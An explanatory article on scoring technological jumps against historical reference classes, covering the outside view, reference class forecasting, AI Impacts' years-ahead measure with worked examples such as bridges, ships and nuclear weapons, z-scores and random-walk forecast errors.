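# Deviation from historical reference classes as a method for forecasting technological breakthroughs

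## What does it mean to compare a development with a historical reference class?

To judge whether a new technology is a breakthrough, forecasters often compare it with a reference class, which is a set of past cases or the earlier part of the same trend. They use the reference class to work out what they should have expected, then measure how far the new development departs from that expectation. They may express the gap in years of earlier progress, in standard deviations, or as a ratio of two growth rates. The practice draws on 1970s psychological research into why plans run late, cost estimation for roads and railways, and statistical work on how fast technologies get cheaper. Since about 2015, researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, first to ask whether AI is likely to advance in a sudden leap, and more recently whether its progress has already sped up.

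### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a research report that became a much-cited paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster has. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, is about how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels sell. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

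Someone who plans a building job step by step pictures it without late deliveries, strikes or freak weather, because each is unlikely. But if there are ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky called this step-by-step planning an "internal approach". As a remedy, they proposed an "external approach", in which the planner asks how long such projects usually take, without trying to predict what might go wrong. Later writers call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view.

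In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's story about working on a team that was writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same point. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known enough to make the better forecast from the start, but he didn't make it until he was asked about comparable teams.

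A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the intuitive estimate toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates usually predict. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies where books of its kind average 4,000, and suppose he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough index of his accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect foresight. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky offered this procedure as a suggestion for better practice and said that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

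They also observed that changing the unit can make it possible to compare projects that look too different. The cost of developing one novel product is a poor guide to the cost of developing another, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets may be quite comparable. A change of unit also makes it possible to compare different technologies. A ship's tonnage and the energy in a kilogram of explosive have no unit in common, but we can measure how many years each is ahead of its own trend.

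### Flyvbjerg's procedure

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure he calls reference class forecasting. The forecaster first finds a class of past projects that is broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class and places the new project in it to estimate its likely result.

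The first recorded use of reference class forecasting came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had worked out for the UK Department for Transport from completed rail projects. Half the projects in that class had overrun their estimates by no more than 40%, and four in five by no more than 57%. A budget with a 50% chance of being enough was therefore £255 million × 1.4 = £357 million, and one with an 80% chance was £255 million × 1.57, or about £400 million. Arup could calculate these figures without identifying what would go wrong. It thought even these figures were too low, because the past overruns were measured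 from the decision to build, and the Edinburgh line had not yet reached that stage.

Forecasters consider the details of the case last, and only within limits. In the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the last step is to judge whether the project is more or less risky than its class. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors. The calculation also depends on the class showing how bad an overrun can get, which is doubtful if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than under the normal, bell-shaped curve.

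Flyvbjerg acknowledges two limits of the method that matter more for breakthroughs than for tramways. Past cases may not help forecasters anticipate an unprecedented outcome, and a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Most construction projects resemble earlier ones, even if they are new to the people building them, whereas breakthroughs are exactly the cases where Flyvbjerg expects the method to be weakest.

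### Two kinds of reference class

In the tram example one class does all the work. Comparisons of technologies usually need two, and it is easy to run them together.

One reference class is the technology's own past. If the aircraft speed record has risen by a steady amount each year, a forecaster can extend that trend to get an expected value for next year. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, applies this approach to single trends. It takes the last data point, adds progress at the past rate, and compares the result with what actually happened.

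A reference class can also be a set of different technologies. Estimating how often trends jump suddenly requires looking at many trends rather than extending one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected 38 trends, including bridge spans, chess programs and transatlantic travel, to use the frequency of sudden jumps as a starting expectation for AI. Because the group deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

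Strictly speaking, only the second of these resembles what Kahneman and Flyvbjerg had in mind. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, loose analogies, and the feeling that an idea sounds too weird to be true. He guesses that perhaps a fifth of the uses involve a reference class. He accepts trend extrapolation as a method but objects to using the term to give it credibility that reference-class forecasting earned. I think most forecasters would agree if pressed, since evidence that past overruns predict future overruns doesn't support extrapolating a straight line from five data points.

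A forecast can properly combine two reference classes, a technology's own past and the records of other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this with cost records for 53 technologies. At each point in a record, it forecasts later costs using only the earlier ones. It estimates each technology's expected rate of change from that technology's own record. It then pools the forecast errors across technologies to estimate how wrong such forecasts tend to be, because a single record of 15 or 20 points is too short to show this well. Judging by experience with many other technologies, it puts the chance that the price of solar panels in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price at roughly 5%.

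### From a record to a measurement

These studies all begin by choosing a metric, and whether a development counts as a breakthrough depends on which one they choose. For the cotton gin, the machine that strips seeds from cotton fibre, AI Impacts lists metrics that include pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injured workers. It estimates that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds per person per day, but tentatively doubts that the machine brought a large, sudden change in cost.

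The forecaster then chooses a reference class. This choice is often disputed and can decide the result. From the class, the forecaster derives an expected value and a spread around it, then subtracts the expected value from the observed one and expresses the difference in some unit.

For fast-changing technologies, this comparison works best on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. A rise from 100 to 200 covers the same distance as a rise from 1,600 to 3,200, and growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line. In Farmer and Lafond's solar example, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. On an ordinary scale, the last few decades of that decline would lie flat along the bottom of the chart.

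Farmer and Lafond write the model behind their forecasts as

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average change per period, and n is a random shock. The best forecast for next year is this year's value plus the drift. The spread comes from the standard deviation of the shocks, which is a measure of how far they typically fall from their average. Because each shock stays in the series, the shocks accumulate, and a forecast ten years out has a much wider spread than a forecast for next year.

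An invented series makes the units concrete. Suppose a laboratory records the brightness of its best lamp every year.

| Year | Brightness | Doublings since year 0 | Doublings in that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | |
| 1 | 174 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 800 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1,393 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 9,051 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Over the first five years, the lamp's brightness rose by an average of 1.0 doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected brightness in year 6 was therefore 6,400, twice that of year 5. Brightness actually rose by 1.5 doublings, half a doubling more than expected.

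- **Years ahead.** At the old rate, 1.5 doublings take a year and a half. They arrived in one year, so the lamp is half a year ahead.
- **Z-score.** The gap divided by the standard deviation is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.
- **Percentile, or "one in N".** If the yearly changes follow a normal curve with that average and spread, a change this large or larger comes up about once in 160 years. It sits at roughly the 99.4th percentile. Kahneman and Tversky's editor used the same unit when he said that only one book in twenty had impressed him more.
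- **Slope ratio.** Growth after year 5 divided by growth before it is 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5, though with one year of data after the break this is a very fragile number.

These figures describe the same lamp but give quite different impressions, so a reader who sees only one should look for the others. AI Impacts only counts jumps of at least ten years, so it would not count this half-year jump. "One in 160" sounds remarkable because the earlier record was so smooth. If the standard deviation had been 0.5 instead of 0.2, the z-score would have been 1 and the rarity about one in six, but the years ahead and the slope ratio would not have changed.

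All of them also assume that whatever produced the first five years was still at work in the sixth. Statisticians call this the generating process, meaning the mechanism of people, money, methods and feedback that produces the data. Farmer and Lafond assume that all 53 technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility. They acknowledge that some trends in their data clearly changed, but found that these changes were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This finding covers the costs of those technologies over those decades, and it may not apply to other cases.

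### Scoring a jump and forecasting one

So far we have only scored the lamp's jump, which means measuring how unusual it was compared with the record after it happened. The "one in 160" is the chance of a gain this large if the old pattern still held. It is not the chance that the old pattern still holds, and it doesn't give the odds of another big gain in year 7. Someone watching 160 such lamps should expect to see one jump like this per year on average, even if nothing new was happening in any of the laboratories.

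The AI company Anthropic made this distinction in its April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview. A slope ratio on the company's internal capability index showed progress accelerating at that model, though the size of the acceleration varied significantly with the data and method. Anthropic wrote that the ratio did not by itself explain the acceleration. It attributed the change to advances by human researchers but largely withheld the evidence as sensitive. It also noted that the slope leading up to a model reflects the work that went into building it, so the ratio could not yet show what the new model would contribute to its successors.

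Forecasting a jump that has not happened takes different evidence. Extending the technology's own trend is of little help because it yields more of the same, so the forecaster has to ask how often comparable trends broke over comparable periods. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that a method which pulls every estimate toward the class average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, but argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. A base rate can therefore support a claim that some share of a class of technologies will leave their trends in the next decade, but a forecaster needs information about individual technologies that predicts breaks to say which ones will.

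## How is a jump expressed in years of earlier progress?

The invented lamp was half a year ahead because it represented a year and a half of progress after only one year. AI Impacts scores historical jumps in the same way. In its example, a metric is rising by two units a year and reaches 600 units. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend.

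For a trend that rises in a straight line, the formula is:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier rate − years since the last value

For an exponential trend, which grows by a constant percentage, the same formula works if the forecaster replaces the values with their logarithms.

### Finding the earlier rate

Estimating the earlier rate takes most of the judgement. At each data point, a researcher at AI Impacts decides which stretch of the record counts as the current trend and whether it is linear or exponential. The researchers usually treat a record that doesn't curve upward as linear, lean toward exponential in doubtful cases, and don't look for better-fitting curves. They then divide the progress between the first and last points of the stretch by the number of years between them.

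AI Impacts calculates the past rate of progress from the first and last points of a trend, whereas many statisticians would fit a line through all the points. AI Impacts considers this shortcut reasonable because the researcher has already picked out a stretch with a consistent trend. The shortcut also suits Farmer and Lafond's model, because the values in between cancel out when you add up the yearly changes to find the average drift. But the answer depends heavily on two records, so an odd value at either end will distort it.

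AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. Before the telegraph, messages traveled only as fast as the fastest ship, whose speed rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 14 knots in 1856, or 0.21 knots a year. The first working cable, in 1858, carried one at the equivalent of about 455 knots. At the old rate, the extra 441 knots would have taken about 2,100 years. AI Impacts puts the jump at 2,085 years.

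That cable failed within weeks, and its replacement came in 1866. Including the first cable in the earlier data raised the average rate since 1841 to about 26 knots a year, more than a hundred times the earlier rate. The second cable was so much faster, at about 35,000 knots, that it was still 1,335 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts researchers generally start a new trend at the third point after two jumps in a row, but not after a single jump. For example, the tallest known structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over some seven thousand years, and then Egypt's pyramid builders broke the height record five times in about a century. The first two pyramids each count as a jump of more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The later ones don't count as jumps, because by then the recent trend predicted large gains.

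### Thresholds and robustness

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judges, without a formula, whether the jump is robust, meaning that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. If the record is short, sparse or erratic, the trend is so uncertain that a new point some way off the best guess isn't very surprising.

The number of years is a poor guide to whether a jump will be judged clearly out of line with earlier progress. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, the Chakzam Bridge of 1430 is 2,230 years ahead of trend and the George Washington Bridge of 1931 is only 132 years ahead. Yet Grace (2020), reviewing the group's findings in *Discontinuous progress in history*, thought only the George Washington Bridge was clearly out of line with what came before. Few records of long spans survive from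 before 1430, so an earlier bridge may have been longer. Two improvements to the cotton gin, in 1747 and 1788, also look like jumps of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts suspects it may be missing earlier developments.

Grace expected further checking to change many details, but she would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three of the developments on her list of robust jumps.

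### The same bridge on two baselines

The George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, has a main span of 1,067 metres. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* describes this as nearly double the span of its largest predecessor. The bridge's deck was also much thinner for its length than those of most long suspension bridges, following a design theory that engineers had not yet confirmed.

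The relevant trend runs from a span of 176 metres in 1826 to one of 564 metres in 1929. If growth was linear, spans lengthened by about 3.77 metres a year. The new bridge added 503 metres, or nearly 134 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two years since 1929 leaves a jump of 132 years.

If growth was exponential, spans were lengthening by about 1.14% a year. The new span was 1.89 times the old record, an increase that would take about 56 years at that rate. Subtracting two years leaves 54. The bridge is therefore a large jump on one baseline and a moderate one on the other, although both use the same start and end points. AI Impacts uses the linear baseline but says that the historical data do not fit either shape closely, and that the choice of baseline can even affect which bridges count as jumps.

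An exponential curve through two rising points is above the straight line through them after the second point, so it reaches any higher value sooner and the jump equals fewer years of earlier progress. The table lists the ten developments that Grace classifies as large, robust jumps. The last column repeats the calculation with the same endpoints and the other curve.

| Development | Metric | Years ahead, per AI Impacts | Years ahead on the other curve |
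| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 (exponential) | about 36,000 (linear) |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship tonnage | 416 (exponential) | about 1,800 (linear) |
| First transatlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 (linear) | about 200 (exponential) |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 (linear) | about 12 (exponential) |
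| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 (linear) | about 60 (exponential) |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 (linear) | about 100 (exponential) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 132 (linear) | about 54 (exponential) |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 (exponential) | about 3.8 million (linear) |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 (linear) | about 28 (exponential) |
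| YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 (linear) | about 33 (exponential) |

Five of the seven jumps that AI Impacts measured against a straight line amount to well under a century of earlier progress when measured against an exponential curve. All seven still exceed ten years, so they would still count as jumps, but the description "more than a century of progress at once" is much less well supported. The exponential figures are not necessarily the right ones, however. Steamship speeds, for example, rose by about 0.2 knots a year both up to 1856 and over the whole period to 1909, which is good evidence for a straight line.

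### The Great Eastern and the hyperbola

The SS Great Eastern was a passenger ship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Because AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. That seems fair, since the world's largest ship three years before the Great Eastern was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship.

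By an old measure of cargo capacity, record warships grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, nearly six times the warship record. Growing that much at the earlier rate would take about 419 years. Subtracting the three years between the 1855 record and the Great Eastern's launch leaves a jump of 416 years. Displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, gives a similar figure of 407 years.

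But the warships' growth was speeding up, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted it well. On this curve, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. One divided by the cube of the warships' tonnage had been falling in roughly a straight line, which would reach zero in about 1869. At zero, the tonnage would be infinite.

The Great Eastern was 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend in tonnage and 13 years ahead in displacement. These low figures are a poor measure of how unusual the ship was. The hyperbola predicted ships of unlimited size within 11 years of 1858, so even a ship a thousand times larger would have been only 11 years ahead in tonnage. That prediction failed almost at once, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Still, the hyperbola gives some reason to doubt the 416-year figure, since the exponential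 baseline averages over two centuries and misses the faster growth near the end. If the exponential trend starts in 1804 instead of 1637, the jump shrinks to about 214 years.

In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere used the ship's length of 211 metres to estimate the jump at about 40 years, close to the 41 years other ships took to overtake it. Counting the years until the ship was overtaken is a different measure, and it requires hindsight. AI Impacts' figure depends only on what people could have extrapolated in 1858, whereas the overtaking date also depends on what shipbuilders did afterwards.

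### Nuclear weapons and narrow metrics

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons represented a jump of about 7,000 years of earlier progress, assuming an exponential trend. Every alternative baseline AI Impacts tried gave more than 3,000 years. The comparison uses the weight of TNT needed to match one kilogram of each explosive. That weight is about 0.5 kg for gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, and 1.85 kg for the best chemical explosive before the bomb. For Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, it is about 4,500 kg, even with the casing and machinery included in the bomb's weight.

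AI Impacts found no clear sign, however, that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar. An early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 money, excluding development costs, while TNT itself cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb.

Some of the other large figures depend heavily on a narrow metric. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump would disappear if the test message were longer than that.

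The speed record for crossing the Atlantic excludes vehicles that can't make the whole trip. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners would average by 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. Aeroplanes then improved for 16 years without affecting the record, and when they could fly far enough, the record reflected all that progress at once. Ballistic missiles had a similar effect. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to far exceed the aircraft record of under 300 knots. Grace thinks that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

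### Famous developments without a large jump

AlexNet, a neural network for labelling images, is often treated as the start of the modern boom in AI. Every entrant in the annual ImageNet contest mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011, but AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured progress by the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and each time found a jump equal to less than ten years of earlier progress. The earlier trend covered only two years, so the result is weak evidence for or against a larger jump.

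The ten-year threshold is also much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. When bridge spans grow by 1.14% a year, a bridge about 12% longer than expected is ten years ahead. If a metric doubles every year, a development has to be about a thousand times better than expected.

Chess programs improved steadily enough for a fairly small jump to stand out. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, reports no jump above its threshold of ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, but a noticeable four-year jump in 2008. The ratings come from a Swedish association that plays programs against each other on standard hardware, and they use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts their results. Andy Jones, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), puts the long-run pace at about 50 points a year. At that pace, a program four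 years ahead is 200 points stronger than expected and should score about 76% against the program the trend predicted, a difference players would notice.

Penicillin is perhaps the most surprising absence. American manufacturers began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944, and it quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been widely used. An earlier drug already worked, though it was unpleasant to take, and on a quick reading of the literature Grace thought penicillin was not much more effective. Its main advantage was that patients tolerated it far better, but AI Impacts had no long-run data on tolerability.

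### What the number of years leaves out

Because the formula divides by the earlier rate, its result grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. Across all of history, the record had risen by little more than a centimetre a year, so the tower was about 9,400 years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts also tracked the height of the tallest structure standing at each date. That height had fallen when some tall old buildings lost their spires, then climbed quickly from 1874 as builders caught up. Against this recent trend, the same 131 metres equal only 54 years of progress. Grace considers the 54-year jump robust, but not the much larger one, because a nearly flat record gives little idea of when the next gain is due.

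Subtracting the years since the last record also means that a gain doesn't count as a jump if it only returns the metric to its old trend. Suppose a metric rises by two units a year, stalls for a century, and then gains 200 units overnight. The gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but 100 years have passed, so AI Impacts records no jump. That makes sense if the question is whether the technology is ahead of its old trend, but it doesn't measure how surprising the gain would be to a forecaster who expected the stall to continue.

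As with the lamp, measuring a jump in years of earlier progress ignores scatter, the ordinary ups and downs around a trend. In 1762, HMS Britannia beat the Royal Navy's tonnage record by 69 tons, or about 3%. Warships were growing so slowly that this put it ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts lists eleven jumps of at least ten years in the navy's tonnage record between 1637 and 1876, and Grace considers only one of them robust, the iron-hulled HMS Warrior of 1860. With so many jumps in one record, a ship ten years ahead of trend was not unusual, but a reader can't tell that from the ten-year figure alone.

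## How is a jump expressed in standard deviations, and how rare does that make it?

A z-score accounts for the scatter that the number of years leaves out, but it depends on a standard deviation that is hard to estimate. Five yearly changes are too few to establish the true average and spread, yet the invented lamp's z-score of 2.5, or about one in 160, was calculated as if they were enough. Allowing for the uncertainty in both lowers the z-score to 2.3 and makes the jump about a one-in-24 event.

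### Why the forecast error grows

The allowance comes from Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, with its constant drift, μ, and its yearly shocks. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent of each other and follow a normal curve with standard deviation K. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to get an estimated drift, μ̂, and extends it τ years into the future. The forecast error is then

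error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>τ</sub>)

where the n's are the shocks of the years being forecast.

The first part arises because the estimated drift is slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The second part is the accumulated luck of the coming years. Since the shocks are independent, their variances add up to τK². Past shocks, which spoiled the estimate of the drift, are also independent of future ones, so the two parts can simply be added:

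variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

A longer record reduces only the second term in the brackets, because next year's shock can't be predicted from past changes, however many there are. With ten past changes, the variance is 1.1K² for a forecast one year ahead, 7.5K² for five years and 60K² for twenty. When the forecast covers more years than the record, most of the uncertainty is about the trend.

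The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. If those years happened to be calm, the estimate will be too small and every z-score based on it will be too large. Farmer and Lafond therefore compare the scaled error with Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one. How heavy the tails are depends on the degrees of freedom, here m − 1. With five past changes they are much heavier than the normal curve's, but with thirty or more the difference is small except for very large gaps.

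### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has ten past yearly changes in the logarithm of a cost, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The next year's log cost is 0.30 below the forecast, so the product is about 26% cheaper than expected. The standard deviation of the one-year forecast error is 0.10 × √1.1 = 0.105, so the z-score is 0.30 / 0.105, or about 2.9.

On a normal curve, the chance of a gap at least that large in that direction is about 1 in 470. On Student's t with nine degrees of freedom, it is about 1 in 107, because the t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten numbers.

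Both answers still assume that the shocks are normal. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume any particular shape can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. The chance of landing at least z standard deviations from the mean in a given direction is never more than

1 / (1 + z²)

For this gap, the upper limit on the probability is about 1 in 9. The real probability may be far smaller, because only an unusual distribution with two possible values reaches the limit. But someone who knows only the mean and variance can't show that the gap is any rarer than 1 in 9. Calculating the limit also requires the true variance, which the forecaster has only estimated from ten numbers.

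The table converts z-scores to rarities on each basis. All the figures are one-sided, meaning that they count surprises in one direction only.

| Z-score | Normal curve | Student's t, ten past changes | Student's t, five past changes | Cantelli's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 134 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
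| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 26 |

The four columns give similar odds for small gaps but very different odds for large ones, which matter most in studying breakthroughs. The estimated rarity of a large gap depends mostly on the choice of curve, and a short record can't show which curve is right. The odds also apply only to a single metric chosen in advance. A forecaster who checks dozens of metrics should expect to find a few impressive gaps by chance.

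The same gap is much less surprising over a longer horizon. If the cost is 0.30 below a forecast made five years earlier, the standard deviation is 0.10 × √7.5 = 0.274 and the z-score is 1.1. The cost should be at least that far below the forecast about one time in seven.

Many analysts would instead calculate the z-score by fitting a straight line through the logarithms and measuring the scatter around it. This treats each shock as temporary, so a bad year pushes the cost off the line but doesn't affect the next year, and errors hardly accumulate. If 0.10 were the scatter around such a line, the five-year gap would be 2.1 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1 in 32 under Student's t. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. Most of their records are too short for standard statistical tests to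 show which model is right.

### Z-scores and years ahead

A gap of 0.30 equals three years of progress if costs usually fall by 0.10 a year, and fifteen years if they usually fall by 0.02. The z-score is 2.9 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how fast costs usually fall.

In real data, though, drift and scatter tend to rise together. Farmer and Lafond found this pattern across 53 technologies, and in their fitted line K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

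This relationship gives a rough idea of how strict AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is. A technology that improves by 0.10 a year would typically have a K of about 0.096, and to get ten years ahead in a single year it would need a gap of 1.0, or about ten standard deviations. One that improves by 0.01 a year would typically have a K of about 0.028 and would need a gap of only 0.10, or between three and four standard deviations. If other metrics behave like these costs, the threshold is therefore stricter for fast-improving technologies, even allowing for their larger shocks. For slow-improving ones, ordinary data errors can be large enough to look like a ten-year jump.

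### Testing the spread on old data

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for the size of forecast errors by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to forecast past costs. They started with cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They used the full records to decide which to drop, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done, so the test covers only technologies that turned out to improve.

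For each of the remaining 53, they estimated the drift and the spread from the latest five changes and forecast every later year they had data for. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, or 6,391 after they limited forecasts to 20 years ahead. They used only five changes so that even short records would yield many forecasts.

Long records contribute heavily to this total, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. By the paper's counting rule, the 79-year record for milk in the United States supplies about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or one in five. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally did not change their results qualitatively.

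Forecast errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, and shrank roughly as expected when the forecasts used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. That suggests the drifts of these technologies were fairly stable, since old data would otherwise have made the forecasts worse. At longer horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, although for horizons of up to 11 years this bias could easily have been due to chance.

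Under the assumption of independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Intervals based on it would therefore have been too narrow, and real gaps would have looked rarer than they were.

### Shocks that carry over

Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that good and bad years tend to run together. In their extended model, part of each shock carries over into the next year:

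yearly change = μ + v<sub>t</sub> + θv<sub>t−1</sub>

Here v is the new shock and θ is the share of the previous shock that carries over. Some carry-over can come from how people record the data. Many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes positively correlated.

If the forecaster keeps the simple forecasting rule, the variance of the error becomes

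σ²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

where σ is the standard deviation of v, and K² = (1 + θ²)σ². With θ at zero, this is the earlier formula again. An approximation is easier to use. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that for long records and distant horizons, carry-over multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

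Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at horizons from one to twenty years. The approximate factor is then 1.9, which widens the interval by about 38%. The one-year z-score in the worked example hardly changes, because K already measures how much the cost varies from one year to the next. The five-year score falls from 1.1 to about 0.8.

Correlation between shocks can change a practical conclusion. Farmer and Lafond's record for solar panels has 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected fall from 2013 to 2030 is 1.7. If shocks are independent, the standard deviation of that forecast is 0.76, and the chance that panels cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is a little over 1%. If shocks are correlated, with θ at 0.63, the standard deviation is 1.03 and the chance is 5%, as Farmer and Lafond report.

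The good fit deserves some caution because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which clearly did not fit the distribution of errors. They attribute the difference at least partly to short records, which give very poor estimates of θ. Still, one value had to fit all twenty horizons, and they point out that such a value might not have existed.

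Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies to compare this method with experience curves, which predict costs from cumulative production. The two methods had similar errors. But the data came almost entirely from the earlier study, so the result is weak independent evidence of how large forecast errors are.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

A famous misuse of z-scores comes from finance. By August 2007, a hedge fund run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value that year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

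*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often daily losses of different sizes should occur if they follow a normal curve. A loss of three standard deviations, or three sigma, should occur about once in three years of trading, one of four about once in 126 years, and one of five about once in 14,000 years. At eight, the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe. At 25, it is about 1.3 × 10<sup>135</sup> years, so the figure of 100,000 years was too small by a factor of about 10<sup>130</sup>.

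Dowd and colleagues left investors to decide whether the bank had been incredibly unlucky or merely incompetent. They acknowledged in a footnote that real losses have fat tails, but called this defence irrelevant because a probability of 10<sup>−36</sup> is for practical purposes the same as 10<sup>−136</sup>.

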